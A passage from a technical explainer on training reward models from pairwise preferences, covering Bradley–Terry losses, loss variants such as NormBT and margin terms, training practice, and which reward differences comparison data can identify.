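The head can output a score at every position, but the usual loss trains only the last one. Nikulkov measured how well the scores halfway through two responses predict which response will win. Standard reward models had an accuracy of 48 to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Nikulkov then added two terms to the comparison loss. One penalises the squared difference between each earlier score and the final score, and the other penalises the squared difference between neighbouring scores. When the outcome is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome. The score after k tokens should therefore approach the average final reward of responses that begin with those k tokens. The program treats the final score as a fixed target in the first term, so that this term changes the earlier scores and not the final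 one.

With the 32B backbone, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent, while accuracy at the end stayed at about 93.5. The 1.7B model improved only from 52.3 to 57.6. The weights on the extra terms have to be small. In a test on the Llama model with only the first term, using a hundred times the usual weight cut final accuracy from 92.6 to 72.8 per cent. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the wrong number. Nikulkov found that the scores only approximate the average final reward. That average depends on which model writes the rest of the response, so it can shift as a policy trains.

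### What Sun, Shen and Ton proved

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, give a mathematical guarantee for the frozen design. They assume that

- the true reward is a smooth function of a known vector with d entries, which the frozen backbone supplies;
- annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for this reward;
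- pairs with a nearly certain winner are rare;
- the head is a multi-layer network with bounded weights, most of them zero, and training brings its loss close to the lowest possible value.

They then bound the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. (They cap the logarithm inside it, because otherwise a single confident mistake could make the average infinite.) Apart from constants, the depth of the network and logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks with the number of comparisons n as

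n^(−k/(k + d)), where k = (1 + α)m.

Here m is the smoothness of the reward, roughly how many times it can be differentiated. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when lopsided pairs are rarer. The bound goes to zero as n grows, so the network eventually learns the true reward differences, even if annotators compare each response only once.

The bound is much less informative about how many comparisons a developer needs. With m = 2 and α = 1, k is 4. Halving the bound then takes four times as many comparisons if the vector has four entries, and more than 10^150 times as many if it has 2,048. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so real networks may learn much faster, perhaps because real vectors vary mainly along a few directions. The guarantee also doesn't cover training the backbone, which changes the vectors.

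Accurate win probabilities do not guarantee equally accurate rewards. Raising the win probability from 0.50 to 0.51 takes a reward difference of 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 takes 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

### The classifier and the 12,000 runs

Choosing the best of several responses requires only their order, so Sun and colleagues asked whether the Bradley–Terry loss is necessary. Their alternative splits each pair, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier on single responses. The classifier's probability for label 1 estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, and the reward is the log-odds of that probability. In the sky example, with strengths of 9, 3 and 1, if the opponent is equally likely to have A's, B's or C's strength, A wins with probability (1/2 + 3/4 + 9/10)/3,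 or about 0.72. The log-odds for A, B and C are 0.93, 0 and −0.93. The order is right, but neighbouring responses are 0.93 apart instead of the 1.10 given by the Bradley–Terry model.

The experiments tested the two approaches on responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without further training on example answers. The prompts came from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models replaced human annotators. They scored both responses and chose the higher-scoring one with probability σ(cΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two scores. Sun and colleagues varied c from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the error rate from 38 to 5 per cent. They also varied how they picked the pairs and used between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, running each setting with five random seeds.

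All the fitted models took vectors from a frozen Gemma 2B as input. One was a three-layer network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, another was the same network trained as a classifier, and the third was a classifier built from decision trees. For every test prompt, each model picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the improvement over the original language model was measured with the simulated annotator's own score. Because the vectors were stored, the more than 12,000 runs took only about 6,000 hours on a single processor core.

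The classifiers generally did better, including at every number of comparisons when c was 1, and their results worsened less as errors increased. The Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' general advantage is surprising because the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Sun and colleagues note that predicting accurate probabilities may be harder than predicting the order, which is all their test measured. They used one default configuration for each type of model and acknowledge that tuning would probably improve the results, so some of the gaps might change.

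### Comparing responses to different prompts

The loss does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that, if rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, pairs from different prompts should on average give more accurate labels. The rewards in these pairs tend to differ more, which makes the choice easier. This is in tension with the advice to compare responses that are close in reward, since wider gaps give more reliable labels but less precise estimates of the size of the difference.

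In the runs with 40,000 comparisons and c equal to 1, pairing responses across prompts clearly improved the fitted models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. When Sun and colleagues used the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. Comparing across prompts helped little when they used the best and worst responses instead. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in reward as the middle-ranked ones, so the benefit could be common in practice.

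Human annotators may not produce the same benefit. The simulated annotator scored every response on one scale, and its errors depended only on the difference between the scores. A person might find it much harder to judge whether a good explanation of the sky is better than a good apology letter, and different people might mean different things by "better".

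## Running the training and choosing variants of the loss

Training starts from a pretrained backbone, a new score head and a shuffled list of comparisons. For each batch of pairs, the program scores the winner and loser of each pair, averages −log σ(Δ) over the batch, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower this average. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in individual judgements but gives fewer updates per pass through the data.

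These runs can be very short. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a 70-billion-weight model on 6,766 pairs in batches of 128, which comes to about 53 updates. They saved a copy of the model every ten updates, tested the last copy and the three whose loss on held-out comparisons was lowest, and reported the one that did best on RewardBench. Their RewardBench scores are probably slightly too high, because they used the same benchmark to choose the model.

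### Why one pass is common

Lambert describes training for one epoch, a single pass through the data, as the most common practice. During the first epoch, each comparison is new to the network, so the loss on a new batch is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen data. From the second epoch on, the network can also lower the training loss by memorising individual pairs, including those the annotators got wrong. Because −log σ(Δ) keeps falling as Δ grows, memorising a pair further always lowers the training loss.

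The usual sign of overfitting is that the training loss falls while the held-out loss rises. Held-out accuracy may not change, because a model can become overconfident without changing which response it scores higher in any pair. Suppose the reward of the human-preferred response is higher by 1 in 70 per cent of held-out pairs and lower by 1 in the rest. Tripling every reward difference raises the average loss from 0.61 to 0.95, while accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

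*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that training for several epochs quickly raised the held-out loss of the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 per cent made little difference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a second epoch drastically raised the held-out loss and lowered RewardBench scores, so extra training can also reduce accuracy. They used two epochs for a different model, which predicted numerical ratings. A rating gives the network a fixed target, which may partly explain why a second epoch was workable for that model.

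### Keeping a ranking together

A reward model can also overfit within a single epoch if the same response appears many times. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 for nine responses. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response could contribute to K − 1 updates, so one epoch was similar to training for several.

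They solved this by treating all the comparisons from one ranking as a single element of a batch. The program scores each response once, computes the loss for every pair, and divides the total by the number of pairs. The division keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as one with four. Grouping the comparisons this way improved both accuracy and loss on held-out data. It also saves computation, since nine responses need nine passes through the network instead of two for each of the 36 pairs. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons.

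Suppose that all nine responses start with equal rewards, so the slope for each pair is one half. The response in fifth place wins four comparisons and loses four, so the pushes on its reward cancel when all 36 pairs are in the same update. If the program shuffled the pairs, it would push that reward up in four updates and down in four others, and each update could lead the network to memorise the response. Even when kept together, the 36 comparisons are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 separate judgements.

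Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, put each prompt and all its responses into one row of text, with the responses in random order. Some prompts had a third response, which annotators made by improving the winner. The researchers describe using a single row as an approximation to scoring the responses in separate rows, presumably because the vector for a later response can depend on the earlier ones. In their tests, it made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

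### The gradient in the network's weights

The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 1, but training changes weights, not reward differences. By the chain rule, the gradient for one judgement with respect to all the weights θ is

∇L = (σ(Δ) − 1) · ∇(r_win − r_lose).

The first factor measures how wrong the prediction was. The second measures how strongly the weights affect this particular reward difference. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to w is

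(σ(Δ) − 1) · (h_win − h_lose).

Its length is 1 − σ(Δ) times the distance between the two response vectors.

Suppose the model misranks two pairs equally, with Δ = −1 in both, so that σ(Δ) − 1 is −0.731. If h_win and h_lose are 1 apart in the first pair and 10 apart in the second, the head's gradients have lengths 0.731 and 7.31. The effect on Δ differs even more, because a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes w by 0.00731 · (h_win − h_lose), which raises Δ by 0.00731 times the squared distance. Δ rises from −1 to about −0.993 in the first pair and to −0.27 in the second, where the winner's predicted chance goes from 27 to 43 per cent.

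Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, argue that this makes reward models learn too little from pairs that differ in one small but decisive detail. In one of their examples, two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number are identical except that one tests whether j is prime and the other tests whether n is, which makes the second one wrong. A backbone is likely to give these programs very similar vectors, whereas a polite refusal and a harmful answer to the same request usually get very different vectors.

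For the backbone, the gradient depends on how differently the two vectors respond to changes in its weights. Xie and colleagues assume that this difference is at most proportional to the distance between the vectors. The length of the whole gradient is then at most

(1 − σ(Δ)) · k · ‖h_win − h_lose‖,

where k depends on the size of w and on the constant in the assumption. This is an upper bound, so it implies that close pairs have small gradients but not that distant pairs have large ones. The assumption could also fail, since two texts might have similar vectors that react differently to a change in the weights.

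The measurements support the argument fairly well. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by prediction error, the gradients within each group grew steadily with distance. Among the RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the closest vectors and the smallest gradients. For Gemma 2B, distance correlated at 0.93 with the length of ∇(r_win − r_lose), computed over all the weights. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

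### Reweighting pairs by distance

Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies the loss on each pair by

μ / (‖h_win − h_lose‖ + ε).

Here μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. The program treats the whole weight as a constant when it computes gradients, so the network can't lower the loss by moving vectors apart to reduce the weight. The running average is needed because typical distances change a lot during training. Without it, the average RewardBench score in one setting was 67.8, compared with 72.3 for the ordinary loss.

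In the example with distances of 1 and 10, if μ is 5.5, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, and both head gradients have length 4.02. The same step of 0.01 now raises Δ by 0.04 in the first pair and 0.40 in the second. NormBT therefore equalizes the gradient lengths, but the reward difference still changes ten times as much for the distant pair.

Xie and colleagues call the influence of distance a bias, which is debatable because it is part of the exact gradient of the likelihood. With a frozen backbone and a linear head, it affects how quickly training approaches the best weights but not what those weights are. It can still matter in practice because developers normally stop after one epoch.

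The experiments used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, trained for one epoch on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. One was a random sample from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data, and the other was a curated dataset from the Skywork project. The table gives RewardBench scores as percentages.

| Backbone and dataset | Plain loss, average | NormBT, average | Plain loss, reasoning | NormBT, reasoning |
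|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in reasoning. Changes elsewhere are mostly small, and some are negative. Llama trained on the Skywork data lost 2.2 points on ordinary chat and 1.1 on safety. In a repetition with 40,000 pairs and five random seeds, NormBT gained 5.2 ± 2.1 points on reasoning and 1.5 points on average, but nothing on safety.

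The results on harder benchmarks were less even. The average rose from 30.1 to 34.2 per cent on RewardBench 2, but only from 57.9 to 59.0 on RM-Bench and from 50.8 to 51.3 on PPE. The code score on RM-Bench did not improve, which is surprising because near-identical programs are the main motivation for the method. NormBT also picked better responses from up to 402 candidates, as scored by a larger reward model, but that model had been trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, so its scores were not independent of the training data.

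All these runs used plain gradient descent with momentum, whereas Ouyang's and Wang's teams used versions of Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight. Adam does not equalise the contributions of different pairs within a batch, so the effect probably remains, but its size could differ. NormBT also risks giving large weights to nearly random judgements, because two responses may have close vectors when they are practically the same. Xie and colleagues had removed pairs with identical ratings, and they warn that noisier data would need similar care.

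### Changing the loss curve

Other variants change how the loss depends on Δ. Two of them use information about how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, subtracted a margin m inside the logistic function:

−log σ(Δ − m).

This shifts the loss curve to the right by m. A pair that the annotator rated as very different has a large margin, and the push on it remains strong until the winner leads by well over m. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues put m outside instead:

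−m · log σ(Δ).

This stretches the curve vertically and has the same effect as including the judgement m times.

The other two variants allow for wrong labels. Label smoothing treats each judgement as mostly a win for the recorded winner and partly a win for the loser:

−(1 − α) · log σ(Δ) − α · log σ(−Δ).

Its slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − α). With α = 0.1, the slope reaches zero at Δ = 2.2, and beyond that point training shrinks the gap between the two rewards. A flip-robust loss assumes that the annotator's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model but the label is then reversed with probability ε. (This ε is unrelated to the constant in NormBT.) The probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ), and the loss is minus its logarithm. However wrong the model is, this loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 2.3 for ε = 0.1. At Δ = −3 its slope has magnitude 0.26, compared with 0.95 for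 the plain loss, so one badly wrong label has much less influence. However, the loss is no longer convex in Δ, and it also corrects the model's real mistakes more weakly.

The table shows each loss at four values of Δ, with m = 2 and α = ε = 0.1. The last column gives the reward difference that minimises the loss on the four judgements from the earlier sky example, where A beat B three times, if the scores can vary freely.

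| Loss | Δ = 3 | Δ = 1 | Δ = −1 | Δ = −3 | Best difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 3.05 | 1.10 |
| Margin inside | 0.31 | 1.31 | 3.05 | 5.01 | 2.71 |
| Weight outside | 0.10 | 0.63 | 2.63 | 6.10 | 1.10 |
| Label smoothing | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 2.75 | 0.85 |
| Flip-robust | 0.15 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 1.98 | 1.47 |

The margin loss does not maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The reward difference that minimises it, 2.71, would mean under the Bradley–Terry model that A wins 94 per cent of the time, but A won only 75 per cent. With a constant m, σ(Δ − m) is the win probability in Rao and Kupper's model of ties. For equal rewards and m = 2, that model predicts a tie 76 per cent of the time, though none of the four judgements was a tie.

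A weight outside the logarithm leaves the best difference at 1.10 only if wins for either response get the same weight. If three annotators slightly preferred A, with weight 1, and one strongly preferred B, with weight 3, the best difference would be zero. The rewards would then reflect votes weighted by strength of preference and would no longer predict how often A wins. NormBT avoids this problem because its weight stays the same when the winner and loser swap places. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would reach the same reward differences with NormBT as with the plain loss. A less flexible network can't fit every pair exactly, and NormBT changes how closely it fits each one.

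Label smoothing and the flip-robust loss are both responses to wrong labels, but they move the fit in opposite directions. With smoothing, the fitted model predicts that A wins 70 per cent of the time, as it would if another tenth of the labels were reversed. The flip-robust loss treats a tenth of the labels as already reversed, so the estimate of how often annotators prefer A rises to about 81 per cent. This estimate maximises the likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model with flips added. The four judgements alone can't show whether that model is better than one with a reward difference of 1.10 and no flips.

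### Comparisons on the same data

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected data suited to testing the strength-based losses. Between three and five annotators compared most pairs and graded the winner as slightly better, better or much better, which gave m values of 1, 2 and 3. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much or had no overall preference. They trained Llama 3.1 70B with each loss, both directly and after training it to predict helpfulness ratings. Xie and colleagues compared the same losses, along with label smoothing, on their Unified-Feedback sample, where m was the difference between the two responses' ratings. Both teams tuned the learning rate for each loss. All figures are average RewardBench scores.

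| Loss | Llama 3.1 70B, trained directly | Llama 3.1 70B, after ratings | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 72.25 | 75.24 |
| Margin inside | 91.5 | 93.0 | 71.23 | 74.15 |
| Weight outside | 92.7 | 93.7 | 72.53 | 74.84 |
| Label smoothing | not tested | not tested | 69.95 | 74.39 |

The weighted loss was the best of these for the 70B model, beating the plain loss by 1.2 points in the runs without preliminary training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues explain this by comparing the losses on pairs with m = 3. When the model scores the winner higher by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. When it scores the winner lower by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss is 9.15. The weighted loss therefore puts more of its weight on serious mistakes. The plain loss still did better on reasoning in the runs without preliminary training,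 at 97.9 per cent against 96.0.

With the smaller models, the weight made almost no difference and the margin made results worse. The quality of the strength labels may explain the discrepancy, as Xie and colleagues suspect for the margin. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found some support for this when they took m from separate ratings of each response instead of direct comparisons. The model trained with the weighted loss then scored 92.9 instead of 93.7, no better than the ratings model it started from.

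Touvron and colleagues found that a margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference, and that a larger margin improved it more. For Llama 3, Dubey and colleagues dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested several losses on the 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 and found that the plain one gave the best balance across the RewardBench categories. Lambert concludes that no variant has become standard, and the plain loss is a sensible default unless the annotators have carefully graded the strength of their preferences.

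Label smoothing did worse than the plain loss in both of Xie's comparisons. It reduces the training signal on most pairs by the same amount, which leaves little for pairs with close vectors, whose gradients are already small. Adding NormBT raised the smoothed Gemma model's score from 69.95 to 73.46. But smoothing may improve the predicted probabilities in ways that a RewardBench score doesn't measure.

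Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested a flip-robust loss that estimates the probability that each pair's label was flipped, using features such as response length. If the estimate exceeds one half, the loss trains the model towards the opposite of the recorded label. They prove that if the flip probabilities are correct and none is exactly one half, the best fit to the flipped data is the same as the best fit to clean data.

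The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the comparison loss to the policy and has no separate reward model. The reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With the small model Pythia-1B and 40 per cent of the training labels reversed, accuracy on clean test pairs was 51.9 per cent with the plain loss, 53.9 per cent with label smoothing and 70.8 per cent with the flip-robust loss. With no added flips, the figures were 68.2, 67.2 and 73.1 per cent.

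The flips were probably easier to detect than real mistakes would be. Xu and colleagues computed a flip probability from each pair's features and reversed the label whenever that probability exceeded 0.8, so the errors followed a consistent rule. The fitted flip model used only the lengths of the responses, which made detection harder, but it still clearly separated flipped pairs from the rest. Accuracy was slightly higher with 40 per cent of labels flipped than with 20 per cent. If annotators made the same number of mistakes at random, the features would not help identify the wrong labels.

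## Which reward differences the comparisons determine

Training returns one reward function, but others may fit the same comparisons equally well. With unlimited data, the developer would know the exact win probability for every pair that annotators compare. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with those probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of a single response is never identifiable, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the win probabilities unchanged. The difference between two rewards is identifiable if a chain of comparisons links the two responses.

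### Why only a constant remains free

The comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that annotators compare. It is connected if one can get from any point to any other along the lines. In the sky example, lines join A to B and B to C, so the graph is connected even though nobody compares A with C.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves each reward difference, and so each probability, unchanged. No amount of data can therefore determine that constant.

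The converse takes slightly more work. Let r and s be two reward functions that give the same win probability for every pair in the data. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities mean equal reward differences. If annotators compare A with B, then

s_A − s_B = r_A − r_B, and hence s_A − r_A = s_B − r_B.

The gap s − r is therefore the same at both ends of every line, so it is the same for all responses joined by a path of lines. If the graph is connected, such a path joins every pair of responses, so s equals r plus a single constant.

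If the graph splits into separate groups, the argument holds within each group, but each group can have its own constant. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses the result in this form. The proof also applies to Thurstone's model, because it relies only on the curve being strictly increasing.

Real data are finite, so the developer has a best fit instead of known probabilities. The same conclusion holds, because the loss on each judgement is strictly convex in Δ. If two sets of rewards had the same lowest loss but disagreed about some pair in the data, the average of the two sets would have a lower loss still, which is impossible. Two best fits must therefore agree on every such difference, and the walk along the lines does the rest. (This assumes that a finite best fit exists, which depends on who won as well as on the graph.)

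The theorem also implies that if m responses form k connected groups, the data determine m − k independent reward differences and leave k constants free, one per group. Any comparison beyond those needed to connect a group closes a loop and checks the model. For instance, comparing A with C would test the prediction that A wins nine times in ten.

### A separate constant for every prompt

Reward datasets usually compare only responses to the same prompt. If r(x, y) fits such data, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits equally well for any function c of the prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A dataset with 50,000 prompts and one pair per prompt has 100,000 responses in 50,000 unconnected pairs, so it can determine 50,000 reward differences and leaves 50,000 constants free. A single prompt can also have more than one free constant, if annotators compare its first response only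 with its second and its third only with its fourth.

The three responses about the sky have rewards of 2.20, 1.10 and 0. A second prompt, "What causes the tides?", has responses D, E and F. Annotators prefer D to E two times in three, and E to F equally often, which fits rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Adding 5 to each of these rewards gives 6.39, 5.69 and 5. The table shows how this changes the predictions.

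| Comparison | First response wins, original rewards | First response wins, 5 added to the tides prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 75% |
| B over C | 75% | 75% |
| D over E | 67% | 67% |
| E over F | 67% | 67% |
| A over D | 69% | 1.5% |
| B over E | 60% | 1.0% |
| C over F | 50% | 0.7% |

The first four rows are the only pairs in the data, so the comparisons can't distinguish the two models. Yet the second model gives a false claim about the tides a much higher reward than the best explanation of the sky.

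If annotators also compare B with E, the model predicts that B wins with probability σ(0.41 − c), where c is the constant added to the rewards for the tides prompt. If B wins 60 per cent of the time, c must be 0, and if B wins 1 per cent of the time, c must be about 5. This one comparison determines all nine reward differences between the prompts. It raises the number of independent known differences from four to five and reduces the number of free constants from two to one.

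A link based on a few judgements is much less precise. If ten annotators compare B with E and six choose B, the best estimate of c is still 0, but its standard error is about 0.65 even if the differences within each prompt are known exactly. A 95 per cent interval for c is about −1.3 to 1.3, which corresponds to a 30 to 84 per cent chance that B wins.

Comparisons across prompts, like those in the simulations of Sun and colleagues, would link the rewards for different prompts. Without them, the reward is safer to use for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, because c(x) does not affect that choice. Rejecting every response with a reward below 1, or reporting that a policy earns more on coding prompts than on poetry prompts, does depend on c(x). *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the example of poems and code to warn that comparisons within each domain give no grounds for comparing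 rewards between domains.

### What the shared weights choose

A trained network's rewards for two different prompts still differ by a definite amount, but part of that difference may come from the starting weights. Suppose a linear head receives a vector with two entries. The first measures the accuracy of the response, and the second is 1 if the prompt asks for code and 0 otherwise. The second entry is the same for both responses in every pair, so its weight, like the bias of a score head, gets no gradient from the comparison loss. If that weight starts at 0.8, every coding response keeps getting an extra 0.8 without other changes to training. Weight decay, which is commonly added to training and shrinks all weights towards zero, would gradually remove the 0.8, but that change would come from the training procedure rather than from evidence about coding prompts.

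In other cases the weights are unique, but the network still assigns reward differences that the comparisons don't determine. Let the second entry be the length of the response in hundreds of words. Annotators' choices within prompts now determine its weight, which might be 0.5. The model will then score a 400-word coding answer 1.5 higher than an equally accurate 100-word answer about the sky. No other setting of the two weights fits as well, because a linear head of this kind can't add an arbitrary constant to each prompt. But the difference of 1.5 assumes that a hundred words are worth the same everywhere, which no annotator has tested. A different backbone could fit the same judgements and give a different value for this difference.

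Training two models from different starting weights or different backbones can help reveal such choices. If the models give similar reward differences within prompts but rank the prompts' average rewards differently, the data probably do not determine the averages. If they rank the averages the same way, that is weaker evidence that the data do determine them, since both models might share the same untested assumption.

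Direct preference optimisation can also leave reward differences undetermined. Its rewards come from the probabilities of a policy, which must add up to 1. Adding a constant to all the rewards would multiply every probability by the same factor, so they would no longer add up to 1. This would rule out a free constant if comparisons connected every response the policy could give, but annotators see only a tiny fraction of possible responses. Suppose there are only three responses, A, B and C, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and β is 1. If annotators compare only A and B, and A wins three times in four, any policy that makes A three times as likely as B fits perfectly. The probabilities of A, B and C could be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives C a lower reward than A, or 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, which gives C a higher one. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment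 than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* identifies this lack of a unique fit as a flaw of the method, and proposes a different preference model whose best fit is always unique.

### Rewards summed over clips of behaviour

In Christiano's experiments, the network gave a reward to each step of a clip, and the predicted preference between two clips depended on their total rewards. Adding a constant c to every step's reward raises the total for an n-step clip by cn, so if both clips have n steps, the difference between their totals doesn't change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the choice between reward functions that differ by such a constant is then arbitrary.

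This constant can matter more than an offset on whole responses, because an agent can often influence how many steps it takes. In a maze that gives a reward of −1 per step and ends at the exit, the best plan is to leave quickly. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, so the best plan becomes never to leave. *Models of human preference* reports that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically poorly without a remedy for the ambiguity, with both simulated and human preferences.

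Comparing clips of different lengths can determine a constant added to the reward at every step. If a 10-step clip and a 15-step clip have the same total reward, adding 0.2 to every step puts the longer clip ahead by 1 and lowers the shorter clip's chance of winning from 50 to 27 per cent. If the other comparisons have already fixed the rewards up to a constant per step, one pair of clips with different lengths and a known win probability determines that constant.

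The method assumes that annotators add up rewards over time. If they judge a clip's average quality instead, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels even when the clips differ in length, and fitting sums to their judgements would give the wrong constant. Still, there is some evidence that extra pairs help in practice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added preferences over pairs of segments that help determine the constant, and the learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often in all its datasets.

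Another remedy is to change the assumption about what people judge. *Models of human preference* proposes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the clip whose behaviour is closer to the best possible. In the maze, adding 2 to the reward at each step changes the best behaviour and therefore each clip's regret, so the preferences would change too. This removes the ambiguity only if regret describes well how annotators choose.

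### The theorems of Skalse and colleagues

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what unlimited comparisons of behaviour could reveal. In their setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and the reward for each step depends on the old state, the action and the new state. The return is the sum of these rewards after discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. A complete trajectory starts in one of the environment's starting states and never ends, while a fragment is a finite piece of behaviour that can start in any state.

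In these theorems, noisy annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with β times the return as the reward, where β is known. Noiseless annotators always choose the option with the higher return.

| Theorem | What annotators judge | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments, with noise | Rewards of steps that can't happen |
| 3.9 | Complete trajectories, with noise | Shaping (explained below); rewards of steps the agent can't reach |
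| 3.10 | Fragments, without noise | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of step rewards; rewards of steps that can't happen |
| 3.11 | Complete trajectories, without noise | At least the scale and everything in 3.9 |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over complete trajectories, without noise | Exactly the scale and everything in 3.9 |

Theorem 3.8 is surprising because it leaves no free constant in the reward. The proof uses an empty fragment, whose return is zero. A one-step fragment with reward R is preferred to it with probability σ(βR), so R is the log-odds of being preferred divided by β. If β is 1 and annotators prefer the step to nothing three times in four, its reward is about 1.1. An empty clip would be hard to show to an annotator, but comparing one-step fragments with two-step fragments would also fix the constant. Adding K to the reward of every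 step raises one-step returns by K and two-step returns by K + γK, and these increases cancel only if K is zero.

Comparisons of complete trajectories determine less about the reward, because they can't show whether it came early or late. For example, potential shaping assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward of each step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot goes from a starting room through a corridor to a goal, with Φ equal to 10 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 9 to the reward for entering the corridor and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the return does not change.

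Shaping lowers the return of a complete trajectory by the value of Φ at its starting state. By Theorem 3.9, shaping doesn't affect the noisy comparisons if Φ has the same value at every starting state, because all returns then fall by the same amount. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is one example in an environment without end states. If annotators compare only trajectories that share a starting state, Φ can differ between starting states without affecting any comparison. The free constant c(x) for each prompt is an example of this if we treat the prompt as a starting state.

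When judgements of fragments are noiseless, how ambiguous the reward remains depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with a single state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second action once. Any change to the rewards that breaks this tie would alter the annotators' answers, so only a change of scale leaves them the same. In another environment, the agent earns a positive reward on its first step and zero afterwards, and replacing that reward with any other positive number would produce the same answers.

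This ambiguity can lead to bad decisions when outcomes are uncertain. A lottery with an even chance of a reward of 3 or nothing is worth 1.5 on average, more than a certain reward of 1. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 preserves the order of the rewards, but the lottery is then worth only 0.75, less than the certain reward. Annotators can rule out such a change by choosing between lotteries, as in Theorem 3.12. These choices determine all returns up to an added constant and a scale factor, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. For noiseless choices between complete trajectories without lotteries, Theorem 3.11 gives only a minimum amount of ambiguity, and Skalse and colleagues note that some environments have more.

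Annotators who make mistakes reveal more about reward differences than annotators who don't. A noiseless annotator always chooses the better clip, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. With β equal to 1, a noisy annotator chooses it 52 per cent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequency of mistakes measures the size of the difference. Thurstone relied on the same fact to build his scale of offences.

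The advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. If annotators misclicked on a tenth of all pairs regardless of how different the clips were, the better clip in every pair would win 90 per cent of the time, and the frequencies would again determine only the order of the clips. The theorems also assume that annotators judge every pair many times and that all the relevant fragments are available. Skalse and colleagues did not analyse data with a minimum or maximum clip length, although real datasets usually have one.

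### Connection as a matter of degree

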